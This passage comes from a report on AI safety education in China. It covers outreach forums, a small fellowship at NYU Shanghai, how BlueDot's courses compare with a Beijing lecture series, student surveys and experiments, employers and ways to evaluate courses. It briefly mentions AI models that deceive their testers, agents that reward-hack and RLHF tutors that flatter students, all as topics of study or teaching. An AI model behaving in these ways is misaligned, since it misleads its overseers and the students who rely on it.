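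Around 2022 Concordia ran a lecture series on alignment, which it called the first in China. The speakers included Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, and Brian Christian, who wrote a popular book on alignment. To publicise the series, Concordia translated several English works on the subject into Chinese.

On 10 June 2023, Concordia co-hosted a full-day forum on AI safety and alignment at the conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a research institute. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua and Stuart Russell of Berkeley discussed how AI decisions could reflect everyone's interests. Huang Tiejun, BAAI's dean, argued that people know too little about building safe AI to end the discussion. A one-day forum could persuade a student to take up alignment, but it is too short to teach technical skills such as training a reward model. Concordia mentions no readings or assignments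 in its account, so the forum is better evidence of outreach than of teaching.

Public records of student AI safety groups at Peking University and Tsinghua are scarce. Groups may still exist, since students who share papers on WeChat and meet in a dormitory leave little public record. But the scarcity suggests that a first-year student might have trouble finding one to join.

Some universities host discussions outside the curriculum. Emmie Hine, a research fellow at SAIF, and Li Wenlong, a law scholar at Zhejiang University, opened one session of a Fudan University seminar on regulating frontier AI (the most capable models). Hine made recommendations for Chinese regulation, and Li compared Chinese and American rules using cases such as AI companions. NYU Shanghai's *AI Series*, a bilingual online mini-course, begins with the question of how important AI safety is to humanity. It also covers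 how to include people who are often left out of discussions of AI governance.

A group in Hong Kong, outside the mainland system, is much easier to find. *AI Safety HK Social 1 Reading Group 1* (2026) invited anyone, with or without experience of AI safety, to register on a public website for a first meeting on 14 May. The reading was *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. It is mostly about the good that AI could do, which makes it a slightly odd choice for a safety group, but newcomers could have a lively debate about what might prevent that good.

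### Twelve fellows at NYU Shanghai

The Arete Fellowship at NYU Shanghai was an eight-week introduction to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their money and careers. AI safety is one of the movement's main causes, but the fellowship was not a course on it. The fellowship began in September 2022 and ran for two semesters. Its founder, who signs as Arghya, describes it in *Retrospective case study of community building landscape*.

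Arghya asked for advice beforehand and carefully chose the group's name, meeting places and email wording. The advertisements didn't use the movement's terms, partly to attract more students and partly because of the political setting. This probably lowered the risk of trouble, but a student could have applied without knowing which movement had inspired the course. Arghya doesn't describe a selection process or give the number of applicants.

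The fellows read a set of articles each week, watched videos and met in groups to discuss prepared questions. The account doesn't mention a project. Arghya adapted the movement's standard introductory course to put slightly more weight on research and numbers, because NYU students tended to want a theoretical explanation before accepting a claim. Those who finished received the title "NYU Shanghai Arete Fellow" and invitations to join other projects and networks.

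In the final semester, nine of the 12 participants attended all the meetings. Participants rated the course 9.6 out of 10 on average, and 11 said they would definitely recommend it. Afterwards, about three went to effective altruism conferences, about four pledged to donate part of their income, at least for a trial period, and about three became vegetarian. One was strongly considering a career in AI safety, and another reported working on how to test recommendation algorithms for bias.

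These numbers are small, and Arghya warns that few people answered the exit survey because it went out after the school year had ended. The participants' suggestions are more useful to someone planning an AI safety group. One wanted more about AI, and another wanted each week's reading to include something from outside the movement, because the movement's articles were full of jargon and their point was sometimes hard to grasp. NYU Shanghai students study in English, so the same articles would probably be harder for students at a university that teaches in Chinese.

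### BlueDot's units beside a Beijing course

Organisers who want a ready-made AI safety course often start with BlueDot Impact, a philanthropic startup that has trained more than 10,000 people since 2022. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* is a free course of 30 hours, which participants take over six days or six weeks. For each unit they spend two to three hours reading and writing, then join about eight others on Zoom for a two-hour discussion led by a specialist. With nine participants, each would have at most

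120 ÷ 9 = 13 minutes

to speak, even if the specialist said nothing. That is still far more than a student gets in a lecture.

BlueDot's course has changed a good deal. *Applications open for AGI Safety Fundamentals*, an announcement for the February 2023 round, describes a course of about four hours a week, with eight weeks of reading and discussion and a four-week project. A 12-unit outline from BlueDot Impact is divided the same way, with four units for the project. The six-unit outline in BlueDot Impact's *The technical challenge with AI* has no project, and participants apply separately for a "Project Sprint" with an expert.

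BlueDot's course pages are in English and don't mention a Chinese version. The nearest comparison in Beijing is BIMSA's short course on the safety of language models, which shows what a lecturer there chose to cover but was not a translation of BlueDot's course.

| Topic | BlueDot, 12 units | BlueDot, six units | BIMSA, five lectures |
|---|---|---|---|
| How language models work | No unit of its own | Participants should already know the basics | Two lectures |
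| RLHF | One unit | Part of the unit on safer training | Part of the last lecture |
| Scalable oversight | One unit | Included, without its own unit | Mentioned once |
| Robustness and control | One unit | A unit on limiting harm | One lecture on attacks |
| Interpretability | One unit | One unit | No lecture of its own |
| Testing and technical governance | One unit | A unit on detecting danger | No lecture of its own |
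| Made-up facts | No unit of its own | No unit of its own | One lecture |
| Project | Four units | A separate programme | None listed |

BlueDot leaves the basics to a separate two-hour course, so it has more time than BIMSA had for testing and for limiting the damage if training fails. BlueDot's students would learn more about catching a model that deceives its testers, though students at the BIMSA lectures would probably better understand what they were testing.

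Some of BlueDot's material would need replacing for a Chinese audience. In the unit on detecting danger, participants spend an hour on how one company tests its models, choosing from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. A Chinese version could add DeepSeek or Alibaba, and have students compare their chosen company's tests with TC260's banks of questions that a chatbot should refuse and questions it should answer. The unit on interpretability could stay nearly the same, since the methods don't depend on the country.

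The last unit, in which participants choose a focus, write a one-page plan and look at jobs and fellowships, would be the hardest to adapt. BlueDot also introduces promising participants to employers and gives small grants. A group in Wuhan could translate the readings in a few weeks, but it couldn't reproduce BlueDot's contacts with employers.

### Clubs, websites, visas and money

The Arete Fellowship's main problem was its official status. NYU Shanghai's student organisations committee worried about foreign influence, especially because of the group's ties to the Centre for Effective Altruism in Oxford. The university wanted the group to meet off campus, work with professors or merge with an existing club. Arghya thought merging with the philosophy or environmental club would compromise its purpose, and he eventually paused the group's activities indefinitely.

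Arghya says the committee's members were Chinese nationals with experience only at domestic institutions, and thinks this made approval harder. The committee might give a different account. This is also a single case at a Sino-foreign university, so it doesn't establish what national rules on student societies or foreign nonprofits require.

The group also struggled to keep organisers, because NYU Shanghai students can spend two semesters at the university's other sites. Some fellows offered to carry on, but Arghya advised them against it, fearing that others would misinterpret what they said in a sensitive political climate. That left the group, which had depended on one foreign student, without a successor.

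Website access is a smaller problem. *China x AI Reference List* (2025), which grew out of a six-week discussion group in 2023, is a Google Doc, and China blocks Google's services, but an organiser could download it and send it as a file. Video calls seem manageable, since BIMSA offered its lectures on Zoom as well as in the classroom. But BlueDot's participants keep in touch on the messaging service Slack, and students who couldn't use it reliably would miss many of the job leads.

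Chinese students can also apply for programmes abroad, though admission doesn't guarantee a visa. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on how AI systems and people can cooperate, opened its 2026 summer school to applicants from any country. A small group of participants will get practical projects, office hours with researchers and career advice.

Longer study abroad is harder to arrange. 80,000 Hours' career guide *China-related AI safety and governance* notes that American authorities have increased scrutiny of Chinese researchers, and that Britain has required security vetting for Chinese postgraduates in AI since 2020. Studying abroad for more than six months may also rule a graduate out of some Chinese public-sector jobs, such as police posts. A summer school is too short to cause that last problem. Foreign teachers may find it easier to travel to China, because it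 introduced a K visa for foreign science and technology professionals in October 2025.

BlueDot has raised $71 million, while a critical forum post, *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*, claims that the founder of China's only technical alignment group was funding it personally because they couldn't work out how to get money from Western nonprofits. The post predates much of the recent growth in Chinese alignment research, and there is certainly more than one such group now. Discussion groups cost little, but difficulty getting funding could still affect a student who needs to rent computing power for a research project.

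### Import the course or let a professor lead it?

The main reason to use a foreign curriculum is to save time. An organiser who starts from nothing has to choose readings, write questions, train discussion leaders and find out which weeks people find dull. *AI Safety Collab 2025 Summer local organizer sign ups open* announces a programme that supports local groups and provides all of this ready-made, with a choice between technical and governance tracks. The programme's eight-week course, which has an optional four-week project, had a completion rate of 63% in earlier rounds. The Arete Fellowship's rate was higher, at 75%, but it had only 12 fellows, so one more dropout would have cut the rate to 67%.

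New groups can also benefit from BlueDot's experience. It has run courses for thousands of participants over several years and has probably found many of the explanations that confuse beginners. A new group in Chengdu teaching a dozen students at a time would need years to learn as much.

Critics doubt that imported teaching will persuade many people in China. The same forum post complains that most members of China's AI safety forums were expatriates or lived abroad, and mainly repeated or translated Western ideas in English. The second part of *AI Safety in China*, a series of forum posts unrelated to Concordia's newsletter, objects to an unwritten test in effective altruism that favours people who promise never to work on making AI more capable. According to the post, Chinese researchers find this test repugnant. It would be especially bad for a student group, because an AI student may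 well want a job at DeepSeek and could do useful safety work there.

Established Chinese researchers have more influence with a dean or a student committee, and a growing number of institutions support them. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States. A group that invited a speaker from such a body would find it easier to answer questions about foreign influence than one whose main contact was in Oxford. 80,000 Hours warns more generally that someone who acts alone in this field can cause harm that falls on others. If one careless group got into trouble, committees at other universities might become wary of the whole subject.

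Locally led groups can still use foreign readings. In 2021, Huang Tiejun, Gao Wen and colleagues published an article summarising approaches to alignment from *Superintelligence*, a book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Huang and Gao were among the best-known AI scientists in China and advised the government on AI.

*Dorms for AI Safety* makes a different proposal, for a residential programme at a Chinese university. Its writer, who lives in both London and Beijing and leads discussions for an online course, asks why Beijing has no AI safety centre that attracts people as Berkeley does. Students would live together, as they do at Schwarzman College or Yenching Academy, perhaps starting with BlueDot's courses in person and moving on to research. The university's name would attract publicity, and student visas could make the programme accessible to people from poorer countries. The writer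 does not know whether the programme is feasible or whether anyone in politics would support it.

A reading group led by a professor takes fewer resources to start and, judging by the Arete Fellowship, might last longer, because the professor would still be there after the student organiser had graduated. NYU Shanghai had already suggested working with professors. Effective altruism would have been an awkward fit in most departments, but an AI safety group could easily meet as part of a machine-learning laboratory's weekly seminar. It could use BlueDot's units on training, testing and interpretability, with Chinese companies as the examples, and the laboratory could lend students computers for a small project. However, students might be slower to criticise the professor's own research than a paper from abroad.

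## What students learn and where the training leads

Universities publish far more about the AI courses they offer than about what students learn from them. Satisfaction scores, such as the Arete fellows' 9.6 out of 10, don't show how much students learned, because students can enjoy a course without learning much. The best evidence so far is a 2026 experiment in Zhengzhou, where six hours of ethics teaching improved students' judgement about using AI in their coursework. Nobody appears to have published a similar experiment on alignment or AI security.

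### Four studies of Chinese students

Two recent papers report experiments. *Information ethics education and artificial intelligence ethical judgment among university students* (Qi, 2026) compares a four-week ethics module with ordinary coursework, and *Designing for AI literacy* (Yu, Lin and Chen, 2026) compares two short videos about image generators. Surveys are more common, but a single survey can't show what a course changed. *AI Literacy Among Chinese Medical Students* reports a very large survey, and *Survey* (Corvino and Li, 2024) covers attitudes to AI risk.

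| Study | Students | Design | Measure | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi | 240 in 16 classes at three Zhengzhou universities | Classes assigned at random | Written answers to six dilemmas | Effect size 0.75 after the module, 0.46 four weeks later | Same dilemmas each time |
| Yu and colleagues | 320 at one university | Students assigned at random | Scored image-making task | Higher scores after the video on AI's principles and limits | One short session, no untaught group |
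| *AI Literacy Among Chinese Medical Students* | 80,355 medical students | One survey | Knowledge, attitude and behaviour | Average scores of 76.0, 71.6 and 32.5 | Self-report |
| Corvino and Li | 1,028 at Peking and Tsinghua | One survey, April 2024 | Opinions | 80% expect more good than harm from AI | Old, and limited to two elite universities |

Qi's classes formed eight matched pairs, and a computer chose which class in each pair took the module. The module's four 90-minute sessions covered ethical principles and official rules, dilemmas for small groups to discuss, how to credit AI's help, and privacy. In the test, students wrote about situations such as handing in an essay that AI had drafted. Two raters scored the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which class each student was in.

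The average score in classes that took the module rose from 2.97 to 3.32, then fell to 3.18 four weeks later. The average in the other classes stayed between 2.92 and 2.94. The effect size in the table is the gap between the groups divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much students' scores vary. An effect of 0.75 is large for six hours of teaching, although the gain is only about a third of a level on the five-point scale.

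The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. With eight pairs, the random choices could have fallen in 2⁸ = 256 ways. Qi checked all of them, and only the real assignment and its mirror image gave such a large difference, a probability of 2 ÷ 256, or 0.008. The module class must therefore have improved more than its partner in every pair.

What the students learned is less clear. Practice alone can't explain the gain, because the comparison classes took the same test three times without improving. But the raters' scoring guide drew on the same international principles that students learned in the first week, so some students may just have learned what a good answer sounds like.

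Compared with the other classes, the module classes were still as far ahead in noticing ethical problems after four weeks, but they had lost 57% of the gain in their stated intentions. Qi didn't test whether these two results really differ, and nobody observed what the students did with their next essay.

All six dilemmas were about academic work, so a student could get full marks without knowing why RLHF can produce an AI tutor that flatters students.

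### Self-ratings and judgement

Many studies of AI literacy rely on students' ratings of their own skills. *The effect of generative artificial intelligence literacy on academic achievement*, for example, used online questionnaires from 744 students across mainland China in autumn 2025. Its 12 questions include one on whether students can use AI skilfully in their daily work.

The experiment by Yu and colleagues shows that such answers are a poor measure of performance. Students watched a video of about six and a half minutes on either how to write prompts or how image generators work and what can go wrong with them. They then made an image and explained their choices. Two instructors scored the work without knowing which video each student had watched, and the students rated their own understanding and critical evaluation.

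The correlation between self-rated critical evaluation and the instructors' scores was 0.474. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the differences in one measure that the other can account for:

0.474² = 0.225, or 22.5%

Students' self-ratings accounted for less than a quarter of the differences in their performance. Self-rated understanding, which had a correlation of 0.396 with performance, accounted for only 16%.

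A rise in self-ratings after a course is even harder to interpret, because teaching can change how students rate themselves without changing their ability. Hearing the words "bias" and "privacy" for a month may make students more confident without making them better at spotting problems with either. Better teaching might even lower their confidence by showing them what they had missed.

This problem is especially serious for ethics questions. *AI Dependence and Self-Reported Creativity Among Chinese College Students* asked students whether they "always comply with ethical principles" when using AI. A student who has never thought about consent can easily agree, but after a good class on it might remember uploading a friend's messages to a chatbot and choose a lower score. The study's four dimensions of literacy, which include use and ethics, also had correlations of 0.68 to 0.95 with each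 other, so the questionnaire could barely distinguish skilled use from ethical use.

Among the medical students, those at elite "Double First-Class" universities reported slightly less knowledge of AI than students at other universities (72.6 against 76.5). This may be because they know less or because they are more aware of how much there is to know.

### Attitudes to risk

Corvino and Li recruited students through online forums open only to members of each university. Of those who answered, 85.3% wanted the Chinese government to regulate AI, and 17.3% thought it could pose an extinction-level threat. Students had to give their WeChat IDs to receive a small payment, so some may have been cautious in answering the question about government regulation.

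The students ranked misaligned AI last among possible causes of human extinction, behind dangers such as nuclear war and pandemics. But when they ranked the risks of AI itself, existential risk received the second-highest number of first-choice votes, after surveillance and loss of privacy. The first ranking alone therefore understates their interest in the subject.

These answers predate the spread of general AI courses and AI agents, so a new survey could look quite different. The wider public has remained optimistic. Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, in which more than 85% of Chinese respondents considered AI more beneficial than harmful.

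Students who are optimistic about AI may still have considered its risks. *Understanding the usefulness–risk paradox in AI writing tool adoption*, a study of Chinese university students writing in a second language, found no significant association between perceived risk and attitudes towards AI writing tools. The study suggests that students may worry about privacy and cheating but still view the tools favourably because they are useful. A course could therefore teach risk well without making students less enthusiastic about AI.

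### Who does the teaching

Qi designed the Zhengzhou module, but the classes' regular instructors taught it after a briefing. They had a written guide for each session and returned a checklist afterwards. This is encouraging for universities like Zhejiang, where most lecturers on the general AI course come from outside computer science. With good materials, an ordinary lecturer can apparently run a useful discussion of AI in coursework. Helping students find a flawed training reward requires more technical knowledge, which a briefing probably wouldn't provide.

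There seems to be no national figure for how many lecturers can teach AI safety, so claims of a shortage are hard to check. Asking lecturers to rate themselves wouldn't be enough. *How to Assess AI Literacy* (2026) gave teachers 25 test questions as well as 15 self-ratings, and its subtitle describes the two measures as misaligned. The survey was in Traditional Chinese, which mainland schools don't normally use, so it isn't evidence about mainland lecturers, but its method would work there.

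Class size could cause a shortage even if every lecturer were competent. Qi's classes had about 15 students. A university with 6,000 new students would need 400 such classes, and at six hours each that makes

400 × 6 = 2,400 teaching hours

a year. If a lecturer teaches 200 hours a year, the module would take up the whole workload of 12 people. Lectures for 150 students would cut the total to 240 hours, but students would lose most of the discussion, and Qi's results wouldn't show whether the larger version worked.

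### Laboratories, companies and state bodies

The most direct route into alignment research is a doctorate in a university group such as Yang Yaodong's at Peking University. Students can also join research institutes such as Shanghai AI Laboratory, which tests Chinese models, or the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which appears to do the same. Zeng Yi, who directs the Beijing institute, also leads the ethics course at the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences.

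Graduates can also look for safety work at companies. In October 2026, *AI Safety in China* covered DeepSeek's efforts to reduce reward hacking by agents and a new safety department at ByteDance, which owns TikTok. A graduate who had trained a small model on a flawed reward would have relevant experience for work like DeepSeek's.

Much of the demand may be for more routine jobs. Companies with public chatbots need people who can test them against official question banks and document the results. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) reports that the think tank CAICT has invited companies to register for its safety assessments. Both CAICT and the companies will need staff who understand the tests.

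Graduates in cyberspace security are well placed for these jobs and for work on standards. According to AI Safety in China, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory chairs a standards group that first met in March 2026, and its vice-chairs come from CAICT, the national cybersecurity emergency team, a police research institute and a state centre for security evaluation. Someone who studied only the philosophy of AI would find it harder to get work at most of these places.

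### The China AI Safety and Development Association

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is another possible employer, but a less obvious one than its name suggests. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found that it was mainly a coalition for representing China in international discussions and advising the government. It brings together universities such as Tsinghua, government-backed research centres and bodies under the industry ministry. Unlike the British and American institutes, it doesn't test models itself.

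The association seems to have had no formal secretariat in mid-2025, and it used a telephone number and address at Tsinghua. A graduate who wanted to do similar work would therefore look for a job at one of its members, such as CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory or the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which all evaluate models. Their tests check for outputs ranging from content that could harm China's image to advice on making dangerous chemicals, though Singer and colleagues found the quality of the evaluations sometimes unclear.

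They expected the association to matter mostly by giving its experts more influence. It has since attracted some attention. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, the association hosted the first plenary on AI safety at the World AI Conference in Shanghai.

Influence abroad doesn't automatically change the curriculum at home. Andrew Yao, one of the scientists behind the association, told the same conference in 2024 that humanity would be "eliminated" if it did nothing about AI. His institute at Tsinghua runs the two AI programmes whose 2022 and 2023 plans require no course on ethics, AI security or alignment. He could start adding such requirements without a new national policy.

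### More papers and more courses

Concordia AI has tracked Chinese research in a series of reports called *State of AI Safety in China*. For the spring 2024 edition, it counted nearly 15 technical papers a month on frontier AI safety over six months and identified 11 key research groups that had written a substantial share of them. A newer edition, published with an interactive website on 14 July 2026, is a better starting point for current figures.

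Comparing editions takes some care because the totals depend on what counts as frontier safety. If one edition included papers on jailbreaks and another treated them as ordinary security, the total could change without any change in research.

Even a real increase wouldn't show that courses had worked. Few of the researchers in Concordia's 2024 count could have taken a course with "alignment" in its title by then. At Peking University, Yang's group published its alignment survey in 2023, while the listing for the alignment course dates from August 2024. Much of the research there seems to have come before the course and provided material for it.

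Later growth could come from new grants, company demand or better open models, which make experiments cheaper. Corvino and Li described Chinese funding for safety research as weak in 2024, so extra money alone might have made a large difference since then.

Suppose a university starts an alignment course and its safety papers rise from 10 to 25 a year, while those at a similar university without a course rise from 10 to 22. The course could then account for only three of the 15 additional papers, and a newly hired professor who also started the course may have written those three.

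### Testing a course with a lottery

A university with an oversubscribed alignment elective could run a fairer test by drawing names for the places and comparing the students who got in with those who didn't. Both groups would have wanted to take the course, so differences in interest couldn't easily explain the results.

At the end of term, each student could receive a small model with a hidden fault, such as rewarding long essays, and have three hours to find it. Examiners who didn't know which students had taken the course would mark the reports. A second test a year later should use a different fault, to avoid repeating questions, as Qi's study did. The researchers should also publish their plan in advance, which Qi didn't do.

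To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of half a standard deviation, using the usual 5% threshold for a false alarm, each group needs about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.5² = 63 students

Two universities could manage that in a year.

Effects on careers would be much harder to detect. If the course doubled the share of students who went into safety work from 5% to 10%, each group would need about

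(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) ÷ 0.05² = 431 students

A university offering one 50-place course a year would need nine years to teach about 450 students. Nine universities could do it in one year, but they would have to keep unsuccessful applicants out of later rounds and then wait several years to see where both groups worked.
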